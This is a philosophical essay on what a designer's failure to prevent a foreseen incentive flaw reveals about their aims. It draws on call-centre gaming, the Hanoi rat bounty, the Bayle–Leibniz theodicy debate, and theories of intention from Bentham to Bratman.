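# What a designer's failure to prevent a foreseen flaw shows about the designer's aims

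## The question and the terms it needs

An incentive scheme rewards people for doing something. Most employers, schools and governments that run such schemes want a result that is hard to observe from day to day, such as well-taught children or a city with fewer rats, so they reward something they can count. People then find ways to raise the count without producing the result. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

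Sometimes the person who designs a scheme foresees a flaw in it, could prevent it, and doesn't. Onlookers then tend to conclude that the designer cannot have wanted what they said they wanted. People draw this conclusion about managers and ministries, and theologians have argued for centuries over a version of it that concerns God. How well justified the conclusion is depends partly on what people mean by it, and the everyday phrase, "they didn't care", has at least three different meanings.

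### The call centre

The manager of a call centre says that the centre is there to solve customers' problems, and decides to pay staff a fixed sum for each call they close. Before the scheme starts, a supervisor warns the manager that staff will close calls without solving the problem, since they earn the same either way. The manager changes nothing. The staff do what the supervisor predicted, so the number of closed calls goes up and customers ring back about the same faults.

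The story is invented, but its supervisor needed no special insight to foresee the problem, because real call centres have had much the same trouble. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown and colleagues, 2005) analysed a year of one centre's records and found that 7% of calls between January and October lasted less than ten seconds. The centre's manager discovered that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The centre took steps to correct this in October 1999, and the share was 2% in the last two months of the year. The paper adds that agents elsewhere do the same, often because an incentive scheme puts too much stress on short calls or on the number of calls handled. Dongyuan Zhan of the UCL School of Management made a similar complaint in Bdaily's *New research reveals the best way to pay call centre workers* (2019), saying that staff rewarded for the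 number of calls they make often ring customers just to hang up on them.

The *designer* is whoever chooses the rules or rewards under which others act. Here that is the manager; in other cases it may be a company, a legislature or a supposed creator. The *true objective* is what the designer wants the system to achieve. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the system rewards instead, here closed calls. *Proxy failure* occurs when the proxy scores well while the true objective suffers. *Gaming* is raising the proxy in ways that do nothing for the true objective.

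*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) traces proxy failure to two conditions. The reward has to matter to the people, animals or brain circuits that compete for it, and the system has to be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that bypass the goal. The call centre meets both conditions. Its staff can raise the count of closed calls by solving a fault or by simply hanging up, which doesn't help the customer. Staying on the line to explain how to avoid the next fault does help the customer, but it lowers the count. Paying staff per closed call therefore encourages them to hang up, especially since, as John and colleagues observe, actions that serve only the proxy often seem to be easier for the people who take them. They use "failure" to mean a divergence between the proxy and the goal, which can be partial, so a centre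 whose staff solve the easy problems and drop the hard ones also has a proxy failure.

By definition, a proxy can fail only relative to something the designer wants. If the manager wanted only a high count of closed calls, the scheme worked. It therefore helps to distinguish the *stated goal*, which is what the designer says the scheme is for, from the true objective. The stated goal is easy to find out, but people dispute whether it is also the true objective.

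The last term is *prevention cost*, which means everything the designer would have to give up to prevent the failure, including other goals. The manager, for example, might have to pay supervisors to listen to recordings, accept longer queues while staff take their time, quarrel with staff who like the bonus, or send a worse report to a head office that watches the count.

### The inference

Written out, the onlookers' reasoning goes as follows.

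1. The designer foresaw the failure.
2. The designer could have prevented it.
3. The designer knew how to prevent it.
4. The designer did not prevent it.

Therefore, the designer did not care about the stated goal.

A flaw shows much less about a designer's aims if the designer did not foresee it. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, paid rat catchers for each dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead and offered the public one cent for each. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents began farming rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the now worthless rats went free and the population surged. Nothing in John and colleagues' account suggests that the officials wanted more rats or no longer minded having them. The account also gives no sign that they foresaw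 the tail trade, so premise 1 is missing.

The four premises concern what the designer knew, could do and did, so a conclusion about what the designer valued needs a further assumption, usually unstated, that a designer who cared would have acted. As it stands, this assumption is too strong, because everyone leaves undone some things they care about. A more careful version is that a designer who cared enough to make the sacrifices that prevention required would have acted. The conclusion then depends heavily on what those sacrifices were.

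### Three things "did not care" can mean

Suppose the premises are true of the call centre. At least three different managers would fit them.

One manager wants the calls to go unsolved, perhaps because frustrated customers buy the firm's more expensive support contract, or because the manager hopes to show that the centre ought to close. A second manager is indifferent to whether the customers' problems are solved and gives them no *weight*, which here means how much of other goods a designer would give up for one more unit of a goal. A third wants the problems solved and would give up something for it, but gives more weight to short queues. For the second and third managers, the unsolved calls are a *side effect*, a result the designer expects but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means.

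The three managers would respond differently to a free and complete fix. The one who cared would take it, the indifferent one would have no reason to take or refuse it, and the one who wanted the failure would refuse it and might even pay to keep things as they were. When the fix is expensive, all three may leave the scheme alone. An onlooker who knows only that the fix was expensive and the manager did nothing has to calculate which kind of manager is likely, using how likely each kind was to begin with and how likely each was to do nothing. Others decline to separate the three, citing the saying that the purpose of a system is what it does.

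In public arguments, people easily move from one of these conclusions to another. In January 2025, British MPs on the Public Accounts Committee reported on the telephone service of HMRC, the United Kingdom's tax authority. According to the BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*, the line cut off 43,690 callers after they had waited 70 minutes in the first eleven months of the 2023–24 financial year, compared with 6,875 in the whole of the previous year. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said that HMRC seemed to be "degrading its own services as a matter of policy", and HMRC was suspected of hoping to push taxpayers online. HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the claims "completely baseless" and noted that waiting times had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April.

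That dispute doesn't involve a proxy, but the reasoning is the same. The committee had warned in 2024 that service was at an all-time low, according to Wired-Gov's *HMRC accused of deliberately poor service and damage to public confidence* (2025), so HMRC could hardly claim not to know about the decline. Clifton-Brown's phrase suggests that HMRC wanted the poor service as a means to an end. The same facts would also fit an authority that gave callers' lost hours no weight, or one that cared about them but funded digital services first. The detail that seems most awkward for HMRC is that its overloaded system cut callers off without warning. More capacity costs money, but a recorded warning would presumably have been cheap.

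Some writers think it is normal for a designer to care about both the stated goal and something else. The management scholar Steven Kerr had called it "folly" to reward one thing while hoping for another. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police department's official job is to fight crime, but much of its useful work resembles social work, and rewarding only crime-fighting would harm both the force and the public. A government cleaning up Eastern Europe's environment might have to keep a filthy factory going for a while. Boettger and Greer argue that in such cases it is better to teach people to handle inconsistent demands than to expect the organisation to remove them.

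On this view, the call-centre manager might pay for speed and rely on training and conscience for the rest. The manager could have reasoned this way, but to show that they did, we would want to see the training.

### What the designer foresaw, and when

The supervisor warned that staff will close calls without solving the problem. Expecting a particular failure like this is *specific foresight*. *General foresight* is the expectation that some failure or other will occur, and it is much easier to acquire. Anyone who has read John and colleagues has a good deal of it, since they argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises wherever their two conditions are met, though countervailing pressures may keep it in check.

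General foresight supports a weaker inference about the designer's aims. John and colleagues argue that designers can hardly avoid proxies in a complex system, because many goals can't be observed directly (nobody can count rats continuously) and choosing consistently between options requires ranking them on some scale. Designers also can't list every way a proxy might go wrong, since that would require predicting the future perfectly. So a designer may be sure that a scheme has a flaw without knowing where it is. Such a designer can still be blamed for failing to monitor the scheme, if monitoring was feasible, but not for leaving a particular flaw unfixed.

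It also matters when the designer learns of the flaw. The manager in the story heard the warning before the scheme began, when changing it meant rewriting a page. If the scheme had instead run for six months before anyone noticed the repeat calls, Premise 1 would be firmer in one respect, because the manager would have a record of the failure rather than a prediction. But prevention would be harder, because staff would be relying on the bonus and budgets would be built around it. And unlike launching a scheme, leaving one in place doesn't require a decision.

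American courts have long faced this second situation. When Congress leaves a court's or an agency's reading of a statute undisturbed, the Supreme Court sometimes infers that Congress agrees with it. In *Interpreting Legislative Inaction*, Eskridge (1988) illustrates the appeal of this inference with a story. Wadlington sends Krattenmaker out for "soupmeat". Krattenmaker brings back beef every week and Wadlington never objects, so presumably Wadlington meant beef. Eskridge accepts the inference about Wadlington but mostly rejects it for Congress, for three reasons. First, the membership of Congress changes every two years, so the members who stay silent may not be those who wrote the law. Second, Congress has two houses and many members, which makes it hard to say what its silence means. Third, Congress makes public decisions through a flawed process, and courts may worsen those flaws by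 inferring approval from a bill that merely stalled.

One of his cases shows how badly the reasoning can fail. In 1970 the federal tax service decided that schools that discriminated by race did not qualify for the tax exemption for educational bodies. At least thirteen bills to reverse the decision failed to get out of committee, and the Supreme Court later took this as a sign that Congress approved. But the tax service had followed the opposite rule before 1970, and Congress had left that alone too, so the same reasoning would show that Congress approved of both rules.

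Eskridge finds the inference most persuasive when the Congress that passed a law had considered and rejected an alternative. The call-centre manager, who was warned before the launch, is closer to that Congress than to a legislature that never got round to an amendment. A manager who had inherited the scheme would be less like that Congress.

### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 fails if the warning never reached the designer, or if the designer read it and did not believe it. A manager who hears twenty gloomy predictions a month may reasonably discount the one that comes true. It is less clear whether the premise holds when someone wants the intended result so much that they choose to ignore any other effects. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest" and listed it among the sources of unanticipated consequences in a 1936 article, which Econlib's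 *Unintended Consequences* summarises. A manager in that state did not quite foresee the failure, but what they wanted explains why, so their motive is still relevant.

Premise 2 may be false because the manager lacked the authority to change the pay scheme. Head office may have set it, or a contract may have fixed it for a year. Or every available alternative may also have been open to gaming. If the centre paid per solved problem, somebody would have to certify that each problem was solved, and if staff did this themselves, they could certify problems they hadn't solved.

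Premise 3 is easy to confuse with premise 1. A designer who knows that staff will close calls early may still not know which scheme would stop them without causing another problem. In the story as told, the supervisor's warning provided only the first kind of knowledge.

An outsider can be wrong about premise 4, even though it looks like plain fact, because they may miss what the designer did. For example, the manager might have left the pay scheme alone but started calling back a sample of customers. The outsider may also look too soon. Anyone who stopped reading in September 1999 would have seen an uncorrected failure in the records that Brown and colleagues studied.

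The unspoken assumption fails when preventing the flaw would have meant giving up so much that even a designer who cared a good deal would have declined. To argue that, one has to know what the manager would have had to give up to use the alternatives, and a count of closed calls doesn't include that information.

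## Bayle and Leibniz on evils that were foreseen and permitted

Around 1700, philosophers argued at length over this inference as applied to God. Most Christians of the time held that God made the world, knew in advance everything that would happen in it, could do anything, and detested sin, yet sin happened. The case is useful because it removes most of the doubts that arise about managers and ministries, such as whether a warning reached them and whether they had the authority and knowledge to act on it. The remaining dispute is over the unspoken assumption that a designer who cared would have acted.

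Pierre Bayle (1647–1706), a French Protestant who taught in Rotterdam, attacked the usual defences of God in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (first published in 1696) and kept up the attack until he died. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, answered him in the *Theodicy* (1710). Leibniz coined the word "theodicy", which now means any explanation of why a good God permits evil.

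The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* reproduces Bayle's own summary of his position, which is that everything comes from a single, infinitely perfect source, that human reason cannot reconcile this with the evil in human life, and that people should believe it anyway. He did not conclude that God is indifferent, but he objected that the defences of God fail by the standards we apply to parents and rulers. Hickson (2013), in *Theodicy and Toleration in Bayle's Dictionary*, argues that Bayle also had a practical motive. For more than a century Lutherans, Calvinists and Catholics had accused one another of making God the author of sin, and if none of them could answer the charge, they all had a reason to stop making it.

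### The mother, the cord and the physician

A common defence was that God gave people free will and then had to respect it. Bayle replied with a story about a mother who lets her young daughter go to a ball, knowing that some of the men there will try to seduce her. Hickson retells it in his introduction to the English edition of Bayle's *Dialogues of Maximus and Themistius* (2016). The mother follows her daughter and watches through the windows as a man charms the girl and leads her upstairs. She could stop him by tapping on the windowpane, but she doesn't, because she has granted her daughter freedom for the evening. Bayle thinks everyone would say that she "loves neither her daughter nor virtue".

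Bayle accepts that there may be a duty not to interfere with someone's freedom, but thinks an emergency overrides it. For example, one should hardly ever pull the Queen's hair, but one should if she is about to fall over a cliff and there is no other way to save her.

The New World Encyclopedia's *Pierre Bayle* tells the story with several daughters, whose mother sends them into temptation while urging them to be virtuous, and draws a milder moral. This mother did not intend her daughters' fall, but she is to blame because she could have prevented it. A mother can be badly at fault and still love her daughters, so her blame shows little about what she wanted.

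Bayle reaches a harsher verdict with his example of a silk cord. Suppose someone gives a man the cord, knowing for certain that the man will freely use it to strangle himself. Bayle says that this kills him as surely as stabbing would, and that the giver desires his death just as much. He adds that the giver may even be more malicious than a stabber, since the giver tries to leave the victim with all the trouble and blame. Bayle applies the example to the gift of free will, arguing that a real benefactor never gives a present that he knows will ruin the recipient.

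In another of Bayle's comparisons, a physician has several remedies that would cure a patient, and knows that the patient would gladly take some of them. The physician picks the one he knows the patient will refuse, and begs him to take it. Bayle concludes that the physician had no desire to cure him. If the physician also knew that refusing the remedy would make the illness fatal, Bayle says that the physician must have wanted the patient dead.

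The physician's choice of the one remedy that the patient refuses is some evidence of malice. A malicious physician would always choose it, while an indifferent one would choose for some unrelated reason, such as which bottle was nearest, and so would pick it only sometimes. But Bayle's last step relies on how much was at stake for the patient, and that is mainly evidence against the physician having cared, since the danger wouldn't deter an indifferent physician either.

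In some of Bayle's other comparisons, the harm is a means rather than a side effect, a difference that the doctrine of double effect treats as morally important. Christians sometimes said that God allowed the first sin so that he could later redeem humanity. Bayle compared such a God to a father who lets his son break an arm so that he can show the neighbours how well he makes casts, and to a king who permits a deadly uprising to show that he can put it down. Both the father and the king need the harm for their display.

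The mother, the giver of the cord and the physician all know exactly what will happen and could easily prevent it. The mother could tap on the glass, the giver could keep the cord in a drawer, and the physician could reach for another bottle. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to conclude that they didn't care, or cared very little. Bayle, however, wanted a general rule, which would also apply where those conditions don't hold.

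### A state at war and its coins

Leibniz copied nineteen of Bayle's maxims into the *Theodicy* and answered them one by one. Bayle puts the inference most plainly in Maxim XII, where he holds that anyone who permits an evil they could prevent either doesn't care whether it happens or wishes it to happen.

Leibniz replies, "By no means." People permit many evils that they could prevent if they put all their effort into it, because they have more important concerns. A state fighting a great war will rarely repair its coinage, but nobody concludes that it wants bad coins or doesn't care about them.

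One such case is enough to refute maxim XII, which is meant to hold for everyone who permits a preventable evil. The maxim does not allow for a designer who would like to be rid of the evil but has a higher priority, such as the call-centre manager who wants problems solved but cares more about short queues.

Leibniz also mentions an exception, the English Parliament, which began repairing its coinage shortly before the Peace of Ryswick, the treaty that ended a long war with France in 1697. He says that others are more likely to praise this than to imitate it. The English case weakens the excuse somewhat, because it suggests that war makes the repair expensive but not impossible, so a state that left its coins alone probably had a choice. We can infer that such a state gave sound coins less weight than whatever it would have had to give up to repair them, at least if it understood the choice,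 but we can't infer that it was indifferent to its coinage.

Bayle's more careful rule, maxim XIV, is that permitting an evil is excusable only when one cannot remedy it without introducing a greater evil. Leibniz accepts this rule and denies only that it counts against God. Since they more or less agree on when permission is excusable, their dispute is over whether God's situation meets the condition.

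When we apply the rule to anyone's motives, we have to decide whose ranking determines which evil is "greater". A manager may sincerely think a long queue is a greater evil than an unsolved fault, while the customers think the opposite. He then passes the test under his own ranking but fails it under theirs. The manager's ranking is the one an onlooker needs to find out what he values, but deciding whether to blame him requires a ranking that can be defended to the customers.

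### Several ends and three wills

Much of Leibniz's case rests on the claim that God has more than one purpose. Bayle's third maxim was that everything in creation is there for the happiness of intelligent creatures. Leibniz agrees that their happiness is the principal part of God's design but does not see how to prove that it is the whole. He argues that a wise God would always make one thing serve several ends, as engineers and architects often do. He says God no doubt values a man more than a lion, but it is far from certain that God prefers one man to the whole lion species.

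Leibniz adds that more of the same good thing isn't always an improvement. Midas was poorer when he had only gold, and nobody sensible would fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Vergil or eat nothing but partridge. Leibniz considers virtue the noblest quality that creatures have, but he thinks a universe containing only virtuous minds would have less good in it than one that also had animals, plants and matter.

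Leibniz distinguishes three wills to explain how a God with several ends can oppose an evil and still let it happen. A will, in his sense, is an inclination towards or against something, and the three differ in how much they take into account. His example is the gift of reason, which human beings misuse and which brings them misfortunes. To use invented numbers, reason might be worth 5 on its own, the misfortunes that come with it might count as −7, and human reason might add 4 to the rest of the universe in ways that don't benefit human beings.

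In his *primitive antecedent will*, God considers each good and each evil by itself. He favours giving people reason because reason is good, and he opposes the misfortunes because they are bad.

The *mediate will* is directed at a combination, here reason together with the misfortunes, and favours it if its good outweighs its evil. With these numbers the total is −2, so the mediate will would reject the combination. Leibniz doesn't believe that reason has done human beings more harm than good, but he supposes it for the sake of argument to show that his conclusion would still hold.

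The *final* or *decretory will* considers everything at once. Human reason contributes 4 elsewhere, which raises the total from −2 to 2. God therefore gives human beings reason, and the misfortunes follow. Leibniz says they happen "by concomitance", meaning that they accompany a greater good and God doesn't choose them for their own sake.

This account explains how a designer, whether God or a manager, can sincerely oppose a result and still approve a plan that contains it without being inconsistent. Maxim XII treats this as impossible.

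Only the last of the three wills leads to an action that an onlooker could observe. If God gave the misfortunes no weight, the total would be 9 and God would still give human beings reason. If God liked the misfortunes and counted them as 7, the total would be 16, with the same result. A God who hates our misfortunes, a God who is indifferent to them and a God who enjoys them would therefore all make the same decree. The three wills show that God could oppose the evil and still permit it, but they give us no reason to think that God did oppose it.

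Leibniz writes that God's goodness admits evil only "with great correctives which repair its ill effects to good advantage", and this could help to separate the three. If the misfortunes really count as −7, God should be willing to give up anything worth less than 7 to remove them while keeping the rest of the plan. So, as with the call-centre managers, we could look for repairs that would sacrifice little and see whether the designer has made them.

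The Stoic Chrysippus had argued that good things require some evil. Bayle replied that a good God would allow only as much evil as those goods needed, and that the world surely contains more. He quoted Plutarch's remark that no part of human life is pure. Leibniz answered that we see too little of the universe to judge whether it contains more evil than it needs. Neither had a way to measure how much evil was needed.

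### Permitting and willing

Many theologians relied on a simpler distinction than Leibniz's. They said that God only permits sin and that human beings will it. John Calvin, who founded the tradition in which Bayle grew up, did not keep permitting and willing apart when he wrote about damnation. In a passage of the *Institutes of the Christian Religion* that Hickson quotes in introducing Bayle, Calvin first describes the damned as people whom God "would leave in destruction", which sounds like permission, and then as people whom God "wishes to give over to damnation".

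Calvin left the details of the doctrine unstated, and his followers filled them in. Theodore Beza and others taught that God willed, and did not merely permit, the damnation of some people, just as he willed the salvation of others. Critics thought this monstrous because it seemed to make God the author of the sins he punished. The followers of Jacobus Arminius, a Dutch theologian who broke with Beza's view, answered that God foresaw the first sin and permitted it without decreeing it.

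Bayle found two problems with the claim that God merely permits sin. He could not understand how a creature that depends on God for its whole existence could be the sole cause of its own act of will. And if human beings alone decide whether they will sin, he could not see how God knew in advance. To solve the second problem, the Jesuit Luis de Molina had proposed that God decides only the circumstances and foresees what people will freely do in them. Bayle replied that God could then have chosen other circumstances, or put other people in the same ones, so that nobody ever sinned. In Bayle's view, a God who chooses circumstances in which he knows people will sin has willed the sin.

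Molina's God is much like the designer of an incentive scheme. The call-centre manager sets the pay knowing it will lead staff to hang up on callers, though he never does so himself. Bayle's maxim XVI gives the similar example of a minister of state who ruins a faction without leaving his study, by using its leaders' passions. He has caused its ruin as much as if he had destroyed it in a surprise attack. In maxim XVII Bayle imagines gunpowder that can choose whether to ignite. A person who knows that it will choose to ignite at eight o'clock, and puts a flame to it then, has caused the explosion.

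Leibniz accepts both maxims, apart from a quibble about the wording of the second, so he can't excuse God by pointing out that human beings made the choice. By the same reasoning, the manager can't excuse himself by blaming his staff. Any excuse must come from the reasons for setting things up that way.

Leibniz replies to the silk cord example in a similar way. He agrees that one shouldn't return a dagger to its owner on learning that he is about to stab someone. But if a judge orders its return and the holder can't prove what he knows, Leibniz says the holder has to comply, since refusing would mean his own destruction. God has no judge above him, but his own wisdom constrains him as the order constrains the holder, by showing him which plan is best. The cord-giver in Bayle's story is under no such constraint, so Leibniz can condemn the cord-giver and defend God, provided that God had a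 reason as strong as the judge's order.

Whether permitting an evil counts as willing it seems to depend on which of Leibniz's wills we mean. God's final will chooses a whole plan that contains sin, so there is some reason to call this "willing the sin". In this broad sense, a designer wills every side effect they knowingly accept, including those they hate. But the harsher half of maxim XII, that the permitter *wishes* for the evil, needs a narrower sense, in which the designer favours the evil taken by itself. It is easy to move mistakenly from the broad sense to the narrow one.

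### What limits on power can excuse

In his tenth maxim, Bayle praises a king who keeps his finances in such good order that nobody can embezzle more highly than one who lets officials steal and hangs them afterwards. Leibniz replies that kings often have a good excuse for tolerating such abuses. A king may be fighting a great war with no choice of generals, so he must humour the powerful ones he has. He may also need money at once, so he turns to the great financiers and overlooks their thefts.

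Leibniz adds that such a necessity usually comes from earlier mistakes, and that God makes no mistakes and needs nobody's help. The king's excuse is therefore no use to God. Bayle also argues in maxim XV that an infinitely powerful creator can give minds and matter any form he wants, so no excuse that depends on limited strength can apply to him.

Leibniz answers that the limit lies in which things can exist together. A sculptor can carve anything he likes from a block of marble, but not everything at once, and a good sculptor makes what he judges best. God can do whatever he chooses, but some goods may exclude others even for him. This reply is coherent, because an all-powerful designer never runs short of money or staff, so all he can lose by preventing a flaw is some other good that could not exist without it.

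Leibniz is less convincing about what good justified permitting the evils. He admits that God could perhaps have made creatures who always have a good will, and that God could put into every soul all the thoughts of which he approves. So God could have prevented the evils, but Leibniz objects that this would have taken perpetual miracles and broken up the general order of things. When Bayle insists that no greater evil stood in the way, Leibniz answers that there must have been one, because God would otherwise have chosen something less than the best. This answer doesn't identify the greater evil, and it won't help someone who already doubts that God chose the best.

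We can also learn more about a designer's aims from a flaw he permits if he is as powerful as Bayle and Leibniz supposed. When a poor king tolerates embezzlers, we can't easily tell whether he is indifferent or desperate. An all-powerful designer is never desperate, so his reason for leaving a flaw in place must lie in what he values, including anything he values more than removing it.

Nicolas Malebranche, a French follower of Descartes, had been more specific about what God might value. As the New World Encyclopedia summarises his view, God wanted to make the best possible world and to make it by the best possible means, which are the simplest. The two aims conflict. Malebranche conceded that God could have made a better world than ours, but only by more complicated means. On this view, God chose the best combination of world and means, and he foresaw the evil that would result but did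 not intend it.

Bayle at first thought this excellent, writing in 1683 that nothing was better suited to resolving "a thousand objections" to God's government of the world. He changed his mind after following Malebranche's long quarrel with another French philosopher, Antoine Arnauld, and came to think that a good God would make as many exceptions as were needed to keep his creatures safe and happy. He wrote that God can put a good intention into someone's mind more easily than a person can fold a napkin.

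The napkin example is a good objection to one reading of Malebranche. Human designers like simple rules partly because exceptions are difficult to manage. A call centre that judged every call on its merits would need more supervision, and staff might not understand how their pay was worked out. God would not have these difficulties. For the defence to work, simplicity has to be valuable for its own sake, and more valuable than preventing the sins and suffering that exceptions would prevent. Perhaps it is, but few people would think a mother loving if she didn't tap on the windowpane because she had a rule against tapping on glass, even if she sincerely admired the rule.

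Leibniz gives a similar reply to the physician comparison. He says that a remedy one person refuses may help another, and that God should not withhold rain because some low-lying fields will flood. This would be a fair defence of a physician who had to choose one medicine for a whole town. But Bayle's physician has one patient and several medicines, and Bayle thought an all-powerful God could treat every patient separately. So the rain example helps Leibniz only if separate treatment is bad in some way, and to show that, he again has to appeal to the value of general order.

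### Goodness assumed and goodness inferred

By Bayle's ninth maxim, Leibniz was complaining that he was "already weary of refuting", since he had to give the same answer every time. He argued, roughly, that an infinitely good, wise and powerful God always chooses the best plan. Since God chose a plan that contains evil, the best plan must contain evil, and God had a sufficient reason for permitting it, whether or not we can see that reason.

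If the first two steps are true, the rest follows. Leibniz writes that he is only trying to show that God must have reasons and that there are no valid opposing reasons, not to find out what God's reasons are. This may well be enough to answer an opponent who says that God's goodness and the existence of evil contradict each other.

Leibniz argues that God, being infinitely good, must have had a good reason to permit the evils he foresaw. This can't help someone who wants to find out whether God is good, because it assumes that he is. Leibniz would have given the same answer if the world had contained twice as much suffering, so the actual amount of suffering doesn't support it. The same reasoning would justify any other designer whose goodness we agreed not to doubt. If we knew for certain that the call-centre manager always acted for the best, we could infer that he had a good reason for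 leaving the pay scheme alone, but nobody knows that about a manager.

In the *Dictionary*, Bayle had already imagined two pagan philosophers debating the designer's character. Melissus believes in one perfect God, and Zoroaster believes in two gods, one good and one evil. Melissus wins as long as they argue from ideas alone. He argues that a being which exists by itself has nothing to limit it, so it must have every perfection, including goodness. Zoroaster does better when they turn to experience. He points to a world of prisons, hospitals, gallows and beggars that also has some virtue and happiness in it. He says that one evil maker would explain a wholly wretched human life, but that two makers explain the actual mixture better than one perfect maker does. Hickson notes that Bayle has Zoroaster claim that the main test of a system is whether it accounts for what experience teaches.

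Bayle's maxim V shows that the good things in the world are also ambiguous evidence of its maker's aims. A malicious being, he says, is capable of giving his enemies magnificent gifts when he knows that they will use them to destroy themselves. Someone who started out certain that the maker was malicious could explain our pleasures as Leibniz explains our pains, as unavoidable accompaniments of a larger plan. The world's goods and evils are evidence of the designer's aims only if we begin with some doubt about those aims and ask which kind of designer would be more likely to produce what we see.

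Leibniz offers a little evidence of his own. When we see something whole, such as a plant or an animal, we admire how well it is put together. If we saw only a broken bone or a piece of flesh, it would look disordered to anyone but an anatomist. He says we have seen only a small part of God's government. Some modern philosophers argue similarly that we couldn't expect to see a creator's reasons even if they existed. But an animal's admirable construction is better evidence of its maker's skill than of its maker's kindness, and Bayle's opponents had never doubted the skill.

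Leibniz also thought Bayle's comparisons were weak, because we know what a physician or a prince is supposed to do. They have "scarce more than the one affair", whereas God has the whole universe to look after. Whether or not this argument defends God, it strengthens the case against human designers with narrow jobs. A physician treating one patient can't easily appeal to a larger plan. A minister running a whole country can do so more plausibly, and we may have to look at much more of the minister's record before deciding whether to believe the claim.

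## Whether foreseeing a result means intending it, in philosophy and law

Bayle held that a man who gives another a silk cord, knowing that he will strangle himself with it, desires his death as much as if he had stabbed him. Leibniz held that someone can foresee an evil, let it happen and still be against it. Philosophers and judges have since argued over much the same point, usually by asking what it means to intend something.

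### Direct and oblique intention

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham drew a distinction that lawyers still use. A person *directly* intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it helped move them to act. They *obliquely* intend it if they foresaw it as likely but the prospect did not help move them to act. Bentham's example was the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag while thinking that he might well hit the king, he intended the king's death only obliquely.

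*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* discusses Bentham's distinction and offers a simple test for direct intention. A person who is certain that her act will cause a death still does not directly intend that death if her act would not have failed had nobody died. Suppose the call-centre manager, who pays staff for each call they close, wants short queues. His plan would have succeeded if the staff had solved every fault and still kept the queues short, so he intends the unsolved calls obliquely at most.

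The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between intending and foreseeing a result unhelpful for moral purposes. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he recommended counting as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad result by pleading that they did not desire it. He imagined a revolutionary who blows up a train to kill an emperor. The revolutionary may regret the deaths of the other passengers, but Sidgwick thought it absurd to say that he did not intend them.

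Sidgwick's argument is fairly strong as an argument about blame. It does little to help an onlooker work out what a designer was aiming for, because under Sidgwick's definition a designer intends every failure he foresees, whether he wants it, dislikes it or is indifferent to it.

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher and a Catholic, attacked Sidgwick's definition in her essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). She imagined a man with a duty to support a child. He might stop paying because he no longer feels like it. Or he might go to prison rather than do something disgraceful, knowing that he could not pay from prison. Sidgwick's definition makes him equally responsible for the lost support in both cases, and Anscombe thought this plainly wrong.

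Her book *Intention* (1957) has an example closer to the call centre. A man earns his living by pumping water into a house's tank, and somebody has poisoned the source. If he pumps in order to kill the people in the house, he poisons them intentionally. If he notices the poison but carries on because pumping is his job and he wants his pay, Anscombe says that he knowingly supplies poisoned water but doesn't do so intentionally. She adds that he can't settle the matter by telling himself he is doing it for the wages, because his other conduct has to be consistent with that motive. Pumping must be his usual job, and he must do nothing outside it to help the poisoning along, such as distracting an inhabitant who is about to notice something odd about the water.

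The man is still appalling. He could save several lives by putting down a pump handle and losing some pay, and he doesn't, so he must give those lives very little weight or none. This inference is equally strong whether or not we call the poisoning intentional, because it rests on how little he would have had to give up. Likewise, a designer can fail to prevent a flaw without intending it and still hardly care about the people it hurts.

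### Bratman's three tests

Anscombe's advice to look at the rest of the man's conduct leaves open what to look for. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, gave a more definite answer in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). His main example, which Di Nucci quotes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, is a pair of pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried a lot about the children but concluded that destroying the plant is worth their deaths.

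Philosophers mostly use the pair to argue about which bombing is permissible. Bratman was more interested in the pilots' psychology, as he remarks in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, which makes his account useful for inferring aims. He thought that an intention plays three roles in a person's planning, each of which gives an onlooker something to check. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) later wrote these roles into a formal logic for artificial agents.

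1. A person who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber must find out when the children will be in school. Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve.
2. A person who intends a result rules out other plans that would prevent it. Suppose a useful troop movement would cause the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has a reason to cancel it, and Strategic Bomber can go ahead.
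3. A person who intends a result keeps track of whether it has happened and tries again if it hasn't. If the children survive, Terror Bomber has unfinished business, while Strategic Bomber is presumably relieved.

Cohen and Levesque build the third role into their definition of intention. To intend something is to have a goal and keep pursuing it until one achieves it, learns that it is impossible, or no longer has the reason for it. An agent can therefore expect a side effect without intending it, since the agent wouldn't try to bring it about if it failed to occur.

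By the second test, a call-centre manager who wanted calls to go unsolved would refuse free software that let staff solve most faults within a minute, even though it would shorten the queues. Suppose the staff are too proud of their work to hang up on anyone, although the pay scheme rewards it. A manager who wanted unsolved calls would then have to intervene, for example by setting a time limit on calls, while one who only tolerated them would leave the staff alone.

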